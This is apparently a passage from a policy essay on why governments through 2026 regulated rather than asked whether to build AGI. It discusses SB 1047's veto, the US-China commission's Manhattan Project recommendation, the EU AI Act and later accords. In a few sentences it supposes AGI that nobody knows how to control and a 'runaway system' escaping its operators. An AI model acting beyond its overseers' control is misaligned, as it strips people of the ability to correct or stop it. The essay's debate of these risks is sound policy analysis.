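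Second, the bill ignored where a system would operate, applying the same strict standards to a large model whether it helped run a power station or answered trivial questions. This is a good objection to most safety rules, and it is why the EU regulates medical software more strictly than games. It is weaker for the harms SB 1047 addressed, because the developer of a general-purpose model does not know who will use it, and someone using it to design a weapon would not disclose that purpose.

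Third, Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. SB 1047 rested partly on forecasts, since no AI model had caused a critical harm. But Newsom had also said that California could not wait for a catastrophe, so the evidence would have to come from tests, which the bill would have required developers to run.

In his message vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom first notes that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he ends by warning against "unnecessarily thwarting the promise of this technology". He does not discuss AGI.

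SB 1047 used a threshold ten times as high as Europe's and a tenth of Aguirre's:

| Rule | Training computation | What happens above the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Testing and risk management |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 FLOP, plus $100 million in cost | Safety plan, shutdown, and no release if the risk is unreasonable |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10^27 FLOP | Prohibition |

Newsom signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills that month, and the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he had brought in outside experts to help the state decide what to do next. In Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), one of the bill's sponsors said Newsom had forfeited the country's most promising chance to put guardrails on AI development. ABC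 News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* quoted a technology law expert who expected other states to copy the bill in their next legislative sessions.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, published on 19 November 2024, was the only official text that answered the question of whether AGI should be built. The first of its 32 recommendations is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members of the commission, drawn from both parties, voted to approve the report.

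The commission recommended that Congress let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the American system for defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. Neither step concerns how to control an AGI once it is built.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission gives its reasons in a separate chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). It argues that some technologies give a lasting advantage to the country that develops them first, and that whoever leads in them will tip the balance of power. China's government has invested heavily in such technologies, as it did when it built an atomic bomb in 1964. The commission describes the two countries as "neck-and-neck" and fears that Chinese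 progress could weaken American economic and military leadership.

However, "neck-and-neck" describes emerging technologies in general, including batteries, where China was well ahead. In AI, according to the chapter, the United States led in models and total computing power, and the United States and its partners had the advantage in advanced chips. The United States could equally try to protect that lead, for instance through tighter export controls, which the commission also recommended. To justify a crash programme, the commission needed to show that China was about to overtake the United States or was itself rushing to build AGI.

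Critics said it had shown neither. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but AGI hardly appears in the report's nearly 800 pages outside the recommendation. China's best-known AI plan, from 2017, is to lead the world in AI by 2030 and build an industry worth a trillion yuan, then about $150 billion. Those are large but fairly ordinary industrial targets. Critics also found basic mistakes in the report, such as references to a nonexistent product, "ChatGPT-3".

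Others thought the mistakes mattered less. A person can get a product's name wrong and still be right that AGI would be enormously important, and a public plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately intended in 2024. Both points are fair, but neither is positive evidence that the race the commission wanted to win was under way.

The definition is a more serious problem because Congress would have to know when the programme had succeeded. The commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system only as good as people would meet the first half of this definition but not the second, which describes something close to superintelligence. The commission may therefore have been recommending a much more dangerous machine than the one it named.

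Some critics compared the report with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. The Soviets had four and the Americans had dozens, but the claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a huge military build-up. The original Manhattan Project is also an awkward model. The United States began it for fear of a German bomb, but Germany was nowhere near building one. The Soviet Union used stolen designs to help build its own bomb, which it tested in 1949, four years after the first American test.

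The main worry was that announcing a race to build AGI would push a rival into competing. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, called an AGI race a suicide race because nobody knew how to control the AGI that the winner would build. In March 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and two co-authors argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an American AGI project would push China to respond, possibly by sabotaging it. Schmidt does not oppose American leadership in AI, so his doubts are harder to dismiss than those of people who want everyone to stop.

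The best defence of the commission is that if AGI is coming anyway, an elected government should be in charge of it. A public programme could at least have inspectors and secure buildings. But the commission proposed paying the existing companies to go faster, which would leave most of the control with them. In November 2025 President Trump compared the Genesis Mission, a separate programme to speed up scientific research with AI, to the Manhattan Project.

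### Why they asked how and not whether

The Millennium Project, a network of futurists, did not directly ask whether AGI should be built in its study of AGI governance, *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023). It put 22 questions to 55 experts from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the EU and Russia, including what powers a UN convention on AGI would need, whether AGIs should have rights, and how to keep criminals from using them. The closest question was how alignment could be achieved and, for anyone who thought it impossible, what would be "the best way to manage this situation". An expert could have answered that nobody should build AGI, but the wording encourages answers about how to live with it.

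The study is a collection of expert views, not a poll. Some experts gave interviews or written answers, and the organisers took the views of others from online statements. The Future of Life Institute and the Dubai Future Foundation paid for it. The organisers thought AGI might arrive in under ten years and feared that, without international rules by then, it could be followed by a superintelligence that people would not like. This is an argument for making rules quickly, and it treats AGI's arrival as something to prepare for.

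Legislators had more specific reasons to avoid the question, beginning with their mandates. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules so that goods and services can cross borders. That is a more natural basis for setting product standards than for deciding humanity's future. The US-China commission's job was to report on how trade with China affected American security, so it had little reason to weigh the risk of extinction against benefits such as cures for cancer. The Lords committee had chosen to consider a three-year period, which excluded AGI expected in ten years.

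Jurisdiction was another obstacle. California can set conditions for companies that do business there, but it can't stop a laboratory in Shenzhen from building AGI. The EU's AI Act may also have made it harder for member states to ban AGI, because it prevents them from restricting the development of AI systems except where it explicitly allows them to.

Competition gave governments an economic reason not to ban AGI. The EU wanted to be "a leader in the uptake of trustworthy AI", and the Lords committee worried that Britain would miss out on an "AI goldrush". A jurisdiction that bans AGI loses companies and tax revenue, while everyone shares any gain in safety. Californians are about 0.5% of the world's population, so if a state ban reduced the risk of extinction, they would bear nearly all of the economic loss and receive about one two-hundredth of the protection. Countries competing with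 each other face the same problem, which is a reason for national governments to make such decisions together.

The evidence was also uncertain. The Millennium Project's experts could not agree on when AGI would come. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought it possible within a few years. The computer scientist Stuart Russell expected that developing the necessary ideas would take at least a decade, and making them work at scale perhaps another. Ministers in Seoul called for more data on the most autonomous systems, and Newsom wanted science to come before rules. They all faced the evidence dilemma, the risk of acting either too early or too late. A duty to test is the easiest response to that dilemma, because it is worth having if the risk of catastrophe is 20% and is only a small burden if the risk is 0.12%. A ban is much harder to defend to voters who believe the lower figure.

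A law against AGI would also need a definition that a court could apply. A judge can establish whether a company used more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model, but deciding whether a system outperforms people at most cognitive tasks would take years of expert testimony, and researchers haven't agreed on which tasks to count. Regulators therefore tended to write rules about the amount of computation used in training, even though they were more concerned with what a model could do.

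These reasons explain why a particular committee or state government did not address whether AGI should be built, but they are less convincing for governments as a whole. If every official body leaves the question to another, the companies decide it by continuing their work.

### What had changed by late 2026

The biggest change in Europe is that the rules can now be enforced. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. This is the strongest power any of these laws gives a regulator over a model like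 an AGI, though it covers the sale of a model and not the decision to build one.

Lawmakers loosened other parts of the Act at the same time. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments of July 2026, covers the deferred dates for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and new enforcement powers for the EU's AI Office. The amended text still set the computation threshold at 10^25 FLOP, even though training runs had grown much larger since GPT-4.

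On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another California AI bill by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It keeps the vetoed bill's 10^26 FLOP threshold but drops the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risks. Newsom had objected in 2024 to rules that singled out the largest models, but that was evidently not his main objection. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq. Both laws require companies to disclose more about how they build powerful AI, but neither lets the state refuse them permission to build it.

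In Britain, the government's AI update of September 2026 listed no bill on the most advanced models. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

The US federal government preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

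The accord goes a little further than the Seoul commitments by calling for outside auditors, but it lacks the promise companies made in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not control. On the day he signed it, Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI. In 2024 most governments avoided the term AGI. The accord's name suggests how much official language had changed two years later, since it refers to superintelligence as though its arrival were settled.

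Four days earlier, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States had announced regular talks with China and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents. The United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The next exchange is due by November. An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking a runaway system for an attack. It does not limit what either side builds, and a treaty to hold back AGI would need both limits and inspections. Still, the channel weakens the assumption, behind the Manhattan Project recommendation, that the two governments could only race.

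The United Nations has moved more slowly and with a wider membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an annual dialogue on governing AI and the scientific panel that its advisers had proposed, which has 40 members. That May, a separate group of experts, chaired by Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, had reported to a council of former Assembly presidents. The group recommended a special session on AGI, an observatory to track progress towards it, a system for certifying safe AGI, and work on a convention and possibly an agency. On 23 September 2026 Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the Security Council on the dangers of what their companies were building, the Associated Press reported.
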